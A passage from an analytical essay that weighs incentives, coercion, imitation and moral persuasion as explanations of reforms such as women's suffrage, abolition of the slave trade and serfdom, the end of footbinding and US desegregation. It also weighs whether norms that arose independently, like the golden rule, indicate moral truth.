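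The war helped British women win the vote partly by accident. Men who moved to barracks or distant munitions works lost their votes, because the law required voters to have lived continuously at one address. The Conversation's *British women would have waited far longer for the vote* describes how Sir Edward Carson, a Conservative, demanded votes for soldiers and so reopened the question of who could vote. Members of Parliament then repeatedly cited women's war service as their reason for now supporting women's suffrage. Some had probably changed their minds, and others may have wanted a respectable reason to stop opposing it.

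Elsewhere, defeat and revolution mattered more than gratitude. Tripp's *War, Revolution, and the Expansion of Women's Political Representation* emphasizes the fall of empires and the creation of new states. Germany's revolutionary government gave women the vote in November 1918. A month later in neutral Sweden, Conservatives who feared revolution accepted a settlement that included women as well as working men, although the threat came mostly from men.

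War also changed some men's attitudes by bringing women into their workplaces. *How do Men come to Value Female Talent?* describes a study by Aneja, Farina and Xu of the US civil service. The share of women among civil servants more than doubled within two years of America's entry into the First World War. Men who had several female colleagues were later more likely to marry women with jobs and to have daughters with careers. The government had hired these women because it needed staff, and the change in values came afterwards.

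### Afghanistan since 2021

The Taliban, who had ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, retook Kabul in August 2021. Within weeks they barred girls from school after the sixth grade. They closed universities to women in December 2022 and medical institutes in December 2024. VOA's *Nearly 1,900 days since Taliban 'temporary' ban of Afghan girls from education* cites UN figures showing that the ban has kept 2.4 million girls out of secondary school. No women were enrolled at universities in 2026, down from 124,000 in 2020.

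The restrictions have kept growing. In November 2025 the authorities in Herat barred women from hospitals unless they wore a burqa. Urgent admissions observed by Doctors Without Borders fell by 28 per cent in the first few days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Taliban's Mandatory Burqa in Herat Assaults Women's Autonomy* (2025). In 2026 the Taliban abolished the equality of men and women before the law, according to Czech public television's *„Prioritou je přežít.“ Taliban vymazal Afghánky z veřejného života* (ČT24). In a UN survey the same year, half of Afghan women said they left home only once or twice a month.

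The group-success explanation is the simplest account of this reversal, because the Taliban won the war and made their own values law. The bargaining explanation also fits, because the rights Afghan women gained after 2001 depended heavily on foreign soldiers and donors, who had little leverage once the soldiers withdrew. International norms have protected women much less than the spread of suffrage might suggest. ABC Color's *La ONU pide a los talibanes garantizar libertades a mujeres y niñas* (2025) reports that the Taliban were still largely isolated in December 2025 despite Russian recognition. They accepted isolation and kept the ban. International norms may work mainly on governments that badly want something from other states.

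Doepke and Tertilt's model is hard to apply here because Afghan fathers have no vote. Many Afghans still want girls to be educated. Down To Earth's *I lived through the first Taliban girls' school ban* describes secret schools in private homes and a protest by girls in Kabul as recently as February 2026, despite arrests and torture. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence against moral discovery than it first seems, since many people's beliefs apparently stayed the same when the rulers changed. But if moral discovery produced those beliefs, it did not give the people who held them the power to protect women's rights.

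### What is left for moral argument

Incentives explain when women gained the vote better than they explain why anyone demanded it. A party can compete for women's votes only once enough people take women's suffrage seriously, and in 1867 few British politicians did. Suffragists spent the next fifty years changing that. Extending the vote to working men helped their argument. Politicians could say that a husband represented his wife when men voted as heads of households, but this answer no longer worked once men voted as individuals. People who believed in equal citizenship then had to explain why it excluded women.

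McCammon (2000) finds that suffrage movements arose in American states mainly because of the resources they could mobilize and the way they presented their arguments, and that political opportunities explained little. Not all of these arguments were moral. A summary of a later project funded by the National Science Foundation distinguishes appeals to justice from appeals to expediency, and notes that campaigners increasingly pointed to other states that had enfranchised women. A man could support suffrage because he thought women would improve the schools, without believing they were his equals.

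Switzerland's referendums on women's suffrage show ordinary men's opinions unusually directly, because male voters had to approve the change. About two-thirds voted against it in 1959, and about two-thirds voted for it in 1971. Unlike a party leader, a male voter gained no supporters by agreeing, and he made his own vote count for less. Switzerland also fought no war and faced no revolution between the two votes. Many men had evidently changed their minds, and moral argument was probably part of the reason. But by 1971 women could vote in every neighbouring country except Liechtenstein, and several Swiss cantons had tried women's suffrage without trouble, so some men may simply have stopped wanting to be the exception.

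## Reforms that spread from state to state

Governments, like the Swiss voters of 1971, may accept a reform because they believe in it or only to stop being the exception. Many states adopted a reform soon after a stronger or more admired state did, and the text of a law does not show whether its rulers passed it out of fear, ambition, embarrassment or conviction.

### Four channels

Reforms spread between states in at least four ways. A stronger state may coerce a weaker one. A government may copy a rival because it expects to lose wars or trade if it doesn't. It may also imitate other states to gain recognition or escape ridicule. Foreigners may also persuade people that the old practice is wrong. Only persuasion fits the discovery explanation directly, although people who adopt a practice for other reasons may later find good reasons for it.

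| Channel | When states reform | How far the reform goes | When the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | After threats or attacks | As far as the stronger state can check | It lapses unless people at home want it |
| Competition | After a defeat or a rival's visible success | To whatever affects power or wealth | It lasts while going back would weaken the state |
| Standing | After ridicule, or before a bid for recognition | To what foreigners can see | It lasts while admired states keep to it |
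| Persuasion | After contact with the arguments, even at some cost | To cases that no foreigner notices | It mostly lasts |

Most of these reforms spread through a mix of these channels. The best evidence comes from how a government behaved where foreigners were not watching and from what its officials wrote to one another.

### British warships in Brazilian harbours

Brazil promised to end its slave trade in a treaty of 1826, when it wanted British recognition of its independence from Portugal. In 1831 it passed a law that declared newly imported slaves free. Officials rarely enforced the law, and over the next two decades traders brought in perhaps 700,000 more Africans. Brazilians still describe something done for show as "for the English to see", a phrase that many people trace to this law.

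In 1845 the British Parliament authorized the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships and bring them before British courts. From June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to capture or burn slave ships, and one warship exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade in September and this time enforced it. Imports of enslaved people fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to fewer than 1,000 in 1852.

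Coercion explains the date better than anything else. Historians also mention planters' debts to slave traders, fear of revolt as the number of Africans grew, and a yellow fever epidemic that many Brazilians blamed on slave ships. These worries may explain why the government enforced the second law after ignoring the first, but they had been building for some time, and none required a decision that summer.

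British captains could stop ships but not free anyone on a plantation, and slavery in Brazil lasted until 1888. Forethought's essay cites British pressure over slavery as a case where outward conformity later changed what people believed. That is only partly right for Brazil, because the mass movement against slavery there was led by Brazilians and arose a generation after the warships left. But the movement did make use of the 1831 law, which had been passed for show. Luiz Gama, a lawyer who had himself been a slave, used it to free hundreds of people who had arrived after it passed or were descended from those who had.

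### Serfdom and military defeat

In Russia, the pressure to free the serfs came from losing the Crimean War to Britain, France and their allies in 1856. The victors did not ask for this reform, but within weeks of the peace Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. His act of 1861 freed about 23 million privately owned serfs, though it made them pay for their land over 49 years.

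Serfdom weakened Russia's army by making it hard to build a trained reserve. A serf became free when he entered the army, but he then served for up to 25 years, so Russia paid for an enormous standing army and had few trained reserves to call up in a war. Dmitry Milyutin, later the war minister, argued in 1856 that the army could not change to short service while serfdom lasted, because it would send large numbers of armed and newly free men home to villages of serfs. Russia introduced general conscription with shorter service in 1874.

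The tsar's remark to the nobles also suggests fear of a peasant revolt, and some of the officials who drafted the act hated serfdom on principle. Prussia's example helps show how much defeat mattered. It began to free its serfs in 1807, a year after Napoleon destroyed its army at Jena. Russia defeated Napoleon in 1812 and kept serfdom for another half-century, although educated Russians had read much the same arguments against it.

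Military competition does not always favour freedom, though. Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants permanently to their lords' estates, partly to support the cavalrymen who held land in return for service. Two centuries later, the army's needs helped to end serfdom.

### Japan and the unequal treaties

From 1858 Western powers made Japan sign treaties that let their consuls try their own citizens for crimes committed in Japan. They justified this partly by the harshness of Japanese justice and would not give it up until Japan had laws they recognized as civilized. The government that took power in 1868 hired a French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, who protested in 1875 after he came across a suspect being tortured. Japan abolished torture as a legal procedure in 1879 and brought in a penal code based on the French one in 1882. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in 1899,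 and the other powers followed.

Western powers had used warships to force the treaties on Japan, but they did not use force to make it stop torturing suspects. Japan's wish for equal standing better explains that reform, and it also explains where reform stopped. Foreign governments cared little about Japanese marriages, and the civil code of 1898 left wives subordinate to their husbands.

Japan's policy in its colonies is clearer evidence of its motives. Japan had replaced flogging with imprisonment at home, but it introduced flogging for Taiwanese offenders in 1904 and for Koreans in 1912, and kept it until about 1920. Officials who had come to think flogging wrong in itself are unlikely to have done this. In the 1930s, when Japan no longer needed to satisfy foreign governments, its police tortured many political suspects. Some Japanese jurists sincerely opposed torture, but the state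 had adopted their view only as far as the treaties required.

### The end of footbinding

Footbinding was cruel by any standard that counts girls' pain. When a girl was about six to eight years old, her mother bent the four smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly wrapped day and night so that it stayed about four inches long. According to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996), the practice spread outward from the imperial palace over several centuries, and by 1835 it affected 50 to 80 per cent of women, depending on the place. The Manchu emperors tried and failed to ban it in 1665 and 1847. Influential Chinese scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century without apparent effect, but it then mostly disappeared within a generation.

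The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that concern for national honour was decisive in ending foot-binding in China. Educated Chinese had long known that the custom was painful and crippling. After Western powers and Japan defeated China in several wars, many educated Chinese began to see it as foreigners did. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that nothing else made China so ridiculous abroad. China was imitating other countries to improve its standing, but the shame influenced people who already had a moral reason to object.

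Honour doesn't explain how an ordinary family could stop binding its daughters' feet without putting them at a disadvantage. Mackie describes footbinding as a convention that each family had reason to follow as long as the others did. Parents who didn't bind their daughter's feet risked leaving her unmarried, so even people who opposed binding practised it.

An invented example shows why families could only leave the convention together. Suppose that 100 families arrange marriages among themselves, and that each family scores 0 when all of them bind. A family that stops alone loses 30 because its daughter will marry badly, but it regains 1 for every other family that also stops. A family that keeps binding gains 0.2 for each family that stops, because its own daughter then stands out. If 30 others stop, a family that joins them scores 0, the same as under the old custom, but it could score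 6 by going back to binding. Once 38 have stopped, a family scores 8 by stopping and 7.6 by binding, so the remaining families will stop without any pressure. The difficulty is keeping the early leavers together until there are 38 of them.

Reformers did this with pledges. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. They took the idea from the American pledge to give up alcohol. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Campaigners also explained the advantages of natural feet, and told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet and that China was losing face. In the example, if such a campaign reduced the initial loss from 30 to 20, only 25 families would have to stop before the rest followed. Mackie's explanation therefore counts national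 honour among the things that made the pledges easier to start.

The anthropologists Bossen and Gates argue instead, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, that mothers bound their daughters' feet to keep them sitting at tedious work, and stopped when the work no longer paid. They interviewed just under 1,800 elderly women in rural China, from the last generation with bound feet (CNN, 2017). They quote a woman whose mother bound her feet when she was seven, warned her that no family would want her otherwise, and then sat her down to spin thread. Binding lasted longest where families could still earn money by making cloth and other goods at home, and it declined when cheaper factory goods arrived.

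Handwork explains the differences between villages better than Appiah's account does. But it doesn't easily explain why wealthy city families were among the first to stop, between about 1900 and 1911, because few of them needed the money from a daughter's spinning. Factory cloth also tended to arrive with railways, schools and officials, any of which could have discouraged binding. And a mother could make a girl spin without crippling her, so the value of the work doesn't by itself explain why mothers bound their daughters' feet.

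The speed of the change favours Mackie. He reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These seem to be years of birth, because a passage quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society* says that none of the women born after 1919 had bound feet. If so, binding ended there only in the mid-1920s, when girls born in 1919 reached the usual age for it, which leaves more time for factory cloth to have had an effect. But a gradual fall in the value of handwork would more naturally have led to a gradual decline in binding, unless families were also waiting for one another to stop.

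A later case supports the idea that pledges can end such a practice. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal who had never heard of his article had invented a similar pledge to stop female genital cutting. Nearby villages were making pledges too. The case offers little evidence about the role of cloth prices in China, but it shows that people can discover the method without a foreign power shaming them.

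Footbinding never came back. This is weaker evidence of changed values than it seems, because a convention of natural feet also sustains itself. Once nobody demanded a bride with bound feet, parents had no reason to bind their daughters' feet, whatever they thought about the rights of girls.

### Desegregation and the Cold War

The United States was the strongest state in the 1940s, so no foreign government could coerce it into ending racial segregation. But it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where people read about lynchings and whites-only restaurants. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) uses State Department files to show that this concerned officials. Consuls reported hostile articles from Fiji, Bombay and Shanghai. After a Mississippi court sentenced two Black fourteen-year-olds to death, the embassy in London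 received 302 letters and petitions of protest. In 1946 Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, wrote that discrimination "has an adverse effect upon our relations with other countries".

Congress would not pass President Truman's civil rights bills, so his administration turned to the courts. The Justice Department filed briefs against segregation in housing, railway dining cars and universities, and in December 1952 it filed one in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case on segregated schools. That brief devoted nearly two pages to a statement by Secretary of State Dean Acheson about the damage racial discrimination did to foreign relations. In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional. Within an hour the Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe.

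The dispatches are good evidence because their writers were reporting a problem to colleagues, not trying to win a case. They show that officials took the problem seriously, but not that it decided the outcome. Dudziak makes no claim about why the justices voted as they did, and she accepts that moral conviction and the votes of Black Americans also influenced Truman. The government could file its briefs only because Black plaintiffs and their lawyers had brought the cases.

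Americans drew opposite conclusions about segregation from the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Briker and Driver show in *Brown and Red* that many segregationists sincerely believed that fighting communism required segregation. They saw integration as the work of an overbearing central government and thought racial equality would cause the discord Moscow wanted. When people told Governor Herman Talmadge of Georgia that segregation helped Soviet propaganda, he asked who cared what *Pravda* printed. Cold War competition gave reformers a strong argument, but Americans still had to decide among themselves what the competition required.

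If the government mainly wanted to improve the country's image, a change in the law would have been enough. In 1955 the Court allowed school districts to delay. *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* (Dudziak 1997) argues that the token integration that the Court upheld in Little Rock, Arkansas, satisfied foreign policy needs. Ten years after *Brown*, little more than 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Large-scale integration came after the protests of the early 1960s, when Congress let the government withhold money from segregated districts and the courts became stricter.

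White Americans' stated beliefs changed more steadily. In surveys by the National Opinion Research Center, the share who thought Black and white children should attend the same schools rose from about a third in 1942 to 96 per cent in 1995, after the Cold War had ended. Dudziak had warned in 1988 that the government's commitment might weaken once it no longer needed to impress other countries. School integration did not last as well as the belief in it. In the South, the share of Black students in majority-white schools peaked at about 44 per cent in 1988 and fell to 23 per cent by 2011. The end of the Cold War may have had little to do with this fall, since part of it reflects a shrinking share of white pupils and judges were also releasing districts from old court orders.

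### How fascism spread

Illiberal practices spread through the same channels between the world wars. After Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922, and especially after Hitler took power in Germany in 1933, fascist movements appeared across Europe and in Latin America. German unemployment fell from about six million to under one million in four years, largely through public works and rearmament, while democracies struggled with the Depression. Many foreigners saw this as proof that dictatorship worked. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, imposed an authoritarian constitution. Its critics nicknamed it "the Polish one" because it resembled Poland's. Italy adopted racial laws in 1938, apparently without a German demand for them. Once the war began, Germany also spread its policies by conquest.

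Some people found fascism convincing, and illiberal policies also spread between democracies by persuasion. In 1907 Indiana passed a law for the compulsory sterilization of people it considered unfit, and other American states followed. Eugenicists presented such laws as modern science, and by 1934 Denmark, Norway and Sweden had sterilization laws too, as did Nazi Germany. People can therefore adopt a reform because of a bad argument, so even evidence that they were persuaded does not settle whether they discovered a moral truth.

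The political scientist Seva Gunitsky finds that such waves depend heavily on contests between great powers. His article *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) finds that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states explain when democracy, fascism and communism spread in the twentieth century, even after accounting for conditions inside each country and copying among ordinary states. A rising power can impose its regime by force or draw other states in through trade and patronage. Its success also gives foreigners new evidence of how well its regime works. The First World War destroyed four empires and left democracies victorious, and a wave of new democracies followed. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in the world in 1922 and only 12 in 1942.

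MacAskill and Moorhouse could only conjecture that modern values would be more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Gunitsky's results make this more plausible for forms of government. They are weaker evidence about private beliefs, which his study does not measure. They also don't show why the democracies won. If free societies tend to be richer or to attract better allies, their victory was less accidental than it looks.

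### Counting reforms that depend on one another

Copied reforms are weaker evidence than independent ones, and statisticians can estimate how much weaker with a simple formula. Suppose that n states each decide whether to adopt a reform, and that any two decisions have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The n decisions then provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred states count for about nine. With a correlation of 0.5, they count for about two, and adding more states would add almost nothing because the total can never exceed 1 / r.

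Nobody has measured this correlation for moral reforms, and it must differ between reforms. The rule also treats all pairs of states alike, although Brazil was far more exposed to British pressure than Russia was. Still, the rule shows that a moderate amount of copying makes a worldwide trend much weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. The nearly universal legal ban on slavery is the clearest example, because so many governments abolished slavery under British or other European pressure, whatever Britain's own reasons were.

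Haiti abolished slavery in defiance of the great powers, so its decision is stronger evidence that values improve by default than that of a small state that signed a treaty under threat of British force. A reform that outlasts the state that sponsored it is also informative, because that state's backing can no longer explain why the reform persists.

### Whether copied norms last

Many reforms do not survive. Gunitsky argues in a later paper that waves of democracy inevitably end in partial or total rollback. "Inevitably" is a strong claim to base on so few waves, but the pattern is real. One likely reason is that governments at the height of a wave adopt institutions that few people at home are ready to defend. Several of the democracies founded after 1918, for example, had powerful enemies in their own armies and civil services from the start.

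In West Germany, by contrast, many people became willing to defend the democracy that the Allies had imposed on them after 1945. In 1951 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked when in the century things had gone best for Germany. Some 42 per cent chose the Nazi years before the war, and only 2 per cent chose the present. By 1970, 81 per cent chose the present. These answers do not prove a moral conversion, because the question invited people to think about their standard of living, which had risen enormously. But West Germans also prosecuted Nazi criminals, taught their children about the Holocaust and kept their democracy through later recessions.

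## Norms that arose separately in different civilizations

A norm that several societies reached without any contact would be better evidence of moral truth than a reform that many states copied, because copying cannot explain it and chance rarely can. To use invented numbers, if each society had a one-in-five chance of adopting a norm by accident, the chance that four isolated societies would all do so is 1 in 625.

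This calculation is valid only if someone chose the norm before looking for it. A scholar who checks 625 maxims against four ancient literatures can expect to find about one in all four by chance. Norms that arose separately can also have causes other than moral truth. Farming began separately in the Middle East, China and the Americas because people in all three places had suitable plants and needed food. Similarly, people everywhere have to raise children, share work and settle quarrels, so they may arrive at the same norms because those norms are useful.

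### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor told a meeting in London about the marriage customs of several hundred peoples. The statistician Francis Galton, who was chairing, asked how many of these cases were independent. He pointed out that customs inherited or borrowed from a common source were only copies of one original. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

Researchers usually try to avoid this problem by studying societies that are far apart. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) explains why this helps but does not solve the problem. A widely used sample of non-neighbouring cultures includes several from the Pacific, and the Maori are likely to resemble the Marquesans more than either resembles the Balinese. About half of the variables in that sample show signs of clustering by ancestry or location. The paper also re-examines claims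 that infectious disease makes societies more authoritarian and less democratic, and finds that the links are weak or absent after accounting for shared ancestry and proximity.

Many researchers do not make such corrections. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed the 100 most cited studies comparing countries' economic development and values, and found that few controlled for this non-independence. In its simulations, most of the common controls were not enough to correct for it.

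The Americas are the best natural test because their peoples had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than 10,000 years before 1492. A norm that existed on both sides of the Atlantic before then almost certainly arose more than once, unless people brought it with them when they first settled the Americas.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse carried out the most systematic search for universal norms. They argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems people face when they could all gain by cooperating. They took seven such problems from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and predicted that people everywhere would regard the behaviour that solves each problem as good.

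To test this, they used an archive of descriptions by anthropologists and other observers. The 60 societies they studied came from six regions, and each had at least 1,200 pages of material and an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements until they settled them all.

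| Behaviour | Example of what coders counted | Societies with evidence of approval | Paragraphs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative | 47 | 214 / 0 |
| Helping one's group | Going to war to defend it | 44 | 127 / 0 |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favour or taking revenge | 43 | 151 / 0 |
| Being brave | Withstanding pain | 32 | 101 / 0 |
| Respecting superiors | Obeying those of higher rank | 35 | 133 / 0 |
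| Dividing disputed goods | Compromising over a border | 9 | 17 / 0 |
| Respecting property | Not stealing | 54 | 218 / 1 |

The only exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described people approving of respect for property.

The method behind the result of 961 to 1 made disapproval hard to find, because coders counted the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. The average society provided evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and only nine provided any on dividing disputed goods. For that behaviour, the coders at first agreed little more often than they would have by chance, because the third coder had included sharing of any kind. Still, the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or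 disapproval, only about whether it expressed approval or nothing relevant. If many societies had despised bravery or family loyalty, some sign of it would probably have appeared.

Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sample reduces Galton's problem without removing it. Of the eleven societies in their Mediterranean region, at least seven are Muslim peoples, including the Hausa, the Kurds and the Somali. If every pair of the 60 societies had a correlation of only 0.1, the formula for copied reforms would count all 60 as about nine independent cases, though nine would still be impressive. But if evolution gave all humans similar moral feelings, as Curry and colleagues partly believe, even societies that never had contact inherited those feelings from the same ancestors.

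The study shows that people approve of cooperation, but not whom they think they should cooperate with. The coders' guide counted favouring one's own group as cooperative and defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues note that societies differed in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A raid to capture slaves could show courage, loyalty and obedience to a chief. Curry and colleagues also expect people to regard some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral, which would mean that the universal part of morality includes some permission to hurt outsiders.

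Agreement on a list of virtues also settles few disputes within a group. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. Both approved of fairness, but each favored the split that paid them more. The player who did more work considered a split in proportion to work fairer, while the other preferred equal shares.

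The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere also have rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may serve cooperation too, for example by preventing infection, but they admit that sexual morality is poorly understood. Their theory could become impossible to refute if every rule counted as cooperation.

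### The golden rule in four traditions

The golden rule seems to go further than a list of virtues, because it asks people to imagine themselves in someone else's place. When a student asked Confucius, who died in 479 BCE, for a single word to live by, he suggested one meaning roughly "consideration" and explained it as not imposing on others what you do not want yourself. In the *Mahabharata*, an Indian epic that grew over several centuries, a sage sums up duty as never doing to another what you consider harmful to yourself. In the Book of Tobit, a Jewish work probably from the third or second century BCE, a father tells his son not to do to anyone what he himself hates. In a speech by the Athenian writer Isocrates from the fourth century BCE, a king tells his subjects not to do to others what angers them when others do it to them.

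These passages are much weaker evidence than the survey of 60 societies, because people collected them for their similarity. Nobody has been as careful to count the ancient traditions that lack such a maxim. The four passages also may not be independent. The Jews had lived under Greek-speaking rulers since 332 BCE, so the author of Tobit may have known Greek versions, although the biblical command to love one's neighbour as oneself is probably older. The Indian passage is hard to date and may be later than Alexander's invasion of India. The Chinese and Greek versions are the most likely to be independent, since there is no good evidence that thinkers in the two places knew of each other at the time. The rule therefore probably had at least two separate origins, and perhaps three or four.

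People who taught the golden rule disagreed about who was owed what. In a speech by Isocrates, a king states it while explaining why his subjects should obey him. In the *Doctrine of the Mean*, an early Confucian text, Confucius says a man should serve his father as he would want his own son to serve him, which keeps fathers above sons. The Roman philosopher Seneca told a slave owner to treat his slaves as he would want his own superiors to treat him, but did not suggest freeing them. American defenders of slavery later accepted the rule in much the same way. A person applying the rule has to decide which features of the other's position to imagine, and someone who believes rank is natural will imagine being a well-treated inferior.

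Still, the rule requires somewhat more than returning favours, since people are supposed to follow it before anyone has done them a favour. Reformers can also appeal to it because their opponents already accept it in principle, which may be why abolitionists used it so often.

### The Axial Age

In 1949 the philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that thinkers in several parts of Eurasia had transformed human thought at about the same time, without much contact. He called the period the Axial Age because he believed history turned on it. These thinkers include Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers. If they independently discovered the same moral truths within a few centuries, the Axial Age would be some of the best evidence for the discovery explanation.

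Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015) proposed a version of the prosperity explanation in *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*. They describe similar traditions stressing self-discipline, and often morality, that appeared between roughly 500 and 300 BCE in China, the Ganges valley and the eastern Mediterranean. In their statistical model, energy use per person, counting food, fuel and other materials, predicted when and where such traditions arose better than population or political complexity did. They suggest that people can value patience and restraint once they feel secure, because hunger and danger no longer force them to take what they can immediately.

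The affluence theory explains why a prince such as the Buddha might find self-denial more attractive than a starving peasant would. But it rests on only three regions, where cities, coinage, literacy and large armies were growing at about the same time, so a model can hardly separate the effect of affluence from the effects of these other changes. The evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi told Scientific American, in *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, that religion might instead have made people richer by helping them cooperate.

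The dates of the Axial Age are also doubtful. Proponents usually place it between 800 and 200 BCE in what are now China, Greece, India, Iran and Israel-Palestine. *A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence* (Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues, 2018) tested this using Seshat, a database of coded information about past societies. Mullins and colleagues checked when societies across Europe, Asia and North Africa first had the traits said to define the Axial Age, such as moralizing religion and legal limits on rulers. Some of these traits had appeared hundreds or even thousands of years before the proposed period, and outside the five regions.

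The Babylonian king Hammurabi, for example, declared around 1750 BCE that the gods had chosen him to stop the strong from oppressing the weak. Yet under his laws a man who blinded a free man of high rank lost an eye, while a man who blinded someone else's slave paid half the slave's price. Another example, from Peter Turchin's blog, is Akhenaten, the Egyptian king who promoted the worship of a single god in the fourteenth century BCE.

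This undermines Jaspers's claim about a single turning point more than it undermines the claim of convergence. If similar ideals arose at many different times, they don't all need to be explained by a shared event in the first millennium BCE, but they also had more time to spread between societies. Seshat's *Featured Publication*, a summary of the project's book on the subject, reports that egalitarian ideals and limits on political authority developed alongside larger and more complex societies. One plausible reason is that a king with an army and tax collectors can do far more harm than a village headman, and also needs the loyalty of far more strangers. Ideals of restraint would then be a response to problems that large states created.

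### Slavery, sacrifice and the obedience of women

Many norms that most people now consider terrible also arose separately. Brown told 80,000 Hours that slavery was historically the norm, and his examples include Greece, Rome, Korea, China and the Islamic world. Slavery also existed in the Americas before 1492.

The Tlingit of the Pacific Northwest, for instance, kept slaves and sometimes killed them at a chief's funeral. Curry and colleagues included the Tlingit among the 60 societies and found evidence that they approved of five of the seven cooperative behaviours.

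Human sacrifice also arose separately in several places. Inscriptions from China's Shang dynasty record more than 10,000 victims, and the Aztecs, who cannot have learned the practice from China, killed captives taken in war. Joseph Watts and colleagues reported in 2016 that 40 of 93 traditional Austronesian cultures, a family spread across the Pacific and Southeast Asia, had practised it. These included a quarter of the most equal cultures and two-thirds of the most stratified. The researchers used a family tree of the cultures' languages to allow for shared ancestry, and found that sacrifice helped to maintain social stratification where it already existed.

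Most societies eventually gave up human sacrifice, and some did so without outside pressure. Egyptian kings stopped having servants killed for their tombs in about 2900 BCE, and the Chinese state of Qin banned a similar custom in 384 BCE. The decline of human sacrifice is a better candidate for independent moral progress than anything in the history of slavery. But rulers may have given it up because they were secure and had less need for terror. The change was also not always permanent. In 1398 the Chinese court had concubines die with the first Ming emperor, and the custom lasted until another emperor ended it in 1464.

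Early Chinese and Indian texts agree on the subordination of women at least as closely as they agree on the golden rule. Chinese ritual texts require a woman to follow her father before marriage, her husband after it and her son in widowhood. The *Laws of Manu*, an Indian legal text, places her under the same three men in the same order, and there is little sign that either tradition borrowed from the other. Anyone who treats the agreement between Confucius and the *Mahabharata* on the golden rule as evidence of moral truth has to explain why the agreement on subordination is not evidence that women should obey men.

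A realist can reasonably answer that men wrote these texts and benefited from them. This suggests a stricter test, because agreement is more convincing when the people who reached it had something to lose by it.

### Antislavery measures in China and Korea

Brown finds unease about slavery in almost every moral tradition, including those outside Europe. An early Buddhist text, for example, lists human beings among the goods that lay followers should not trade in, but monastic rules barred slaves from joining the order without their owners' consent.

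Wang Mang, who seized the Chinese throne in 9 CE, went further and forbade the sale of land and slaves. He complained that traders penned people up like cattle, although humans were the noblest creatures. He also wanted to weaken the great landowning families, whose slaves and tenants reduced the number of taxpayers. Owners could keep the slaves they had, and his government enslaved people convicted of illegal coining, along with their neighbours. He withdrew the ban in 12 CE after strong opposition.

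Emperor Guangwu had no reason to honour Wang Mang, but in 35 CE, after Wang Mang's death, he too declared that humans were the noblest creatures. He ordered that killing a slave should count as no lesser crime than other killings. That protection also lapsed, and under the Tang code of 653 a master who killed an innocent slave faced only a year of penal servitude.

Korean kings had similar motives. In 956 King Gwangjong ordered a review of slaves' status and freed many whom powerful families had enslaved during recent wars. This weakened his rivals and gave him more taxpayers. In 987 a later king allowed owners to reclaim some of them. In 1801 the government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves and burned their registers. The decree described all the people as the king's children. By then so many government slaves had run away that the payments collected from them had dwindled, and as commoners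 they would owe ordinary taxes.

European influence probably did not cause Korea's act of 1801, since Korea barred Westerners and was executing Catholics that same year. The act lasted, but it did not free privately owned slaves. Korea did not end hereditary slavery until 1886, and the government that legally abolished all slavery in 1894 had come to power with Japan's help. These measures show that people outside Europe could object to slavery on moral grounds without European influence. They succeeded best where the state owned the slaves and expected to gain from freeing them.

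### Cooperation or moral truth

The norms with the strongest evidence of independent origin are loyalty to family and group, reciprocity, courage and some respect for property. Cooperation explains these norms at least as well as moral truth does, and it explains their limits better. Groups need their members to help one another, but they can often gain by enslaving outsiders. In the game theory that Curry and colleagues use, even fairness depends on power. One solution to a dispute divides the goods by bargaining strength, so the shares are equal only when the two sides are equally strong.

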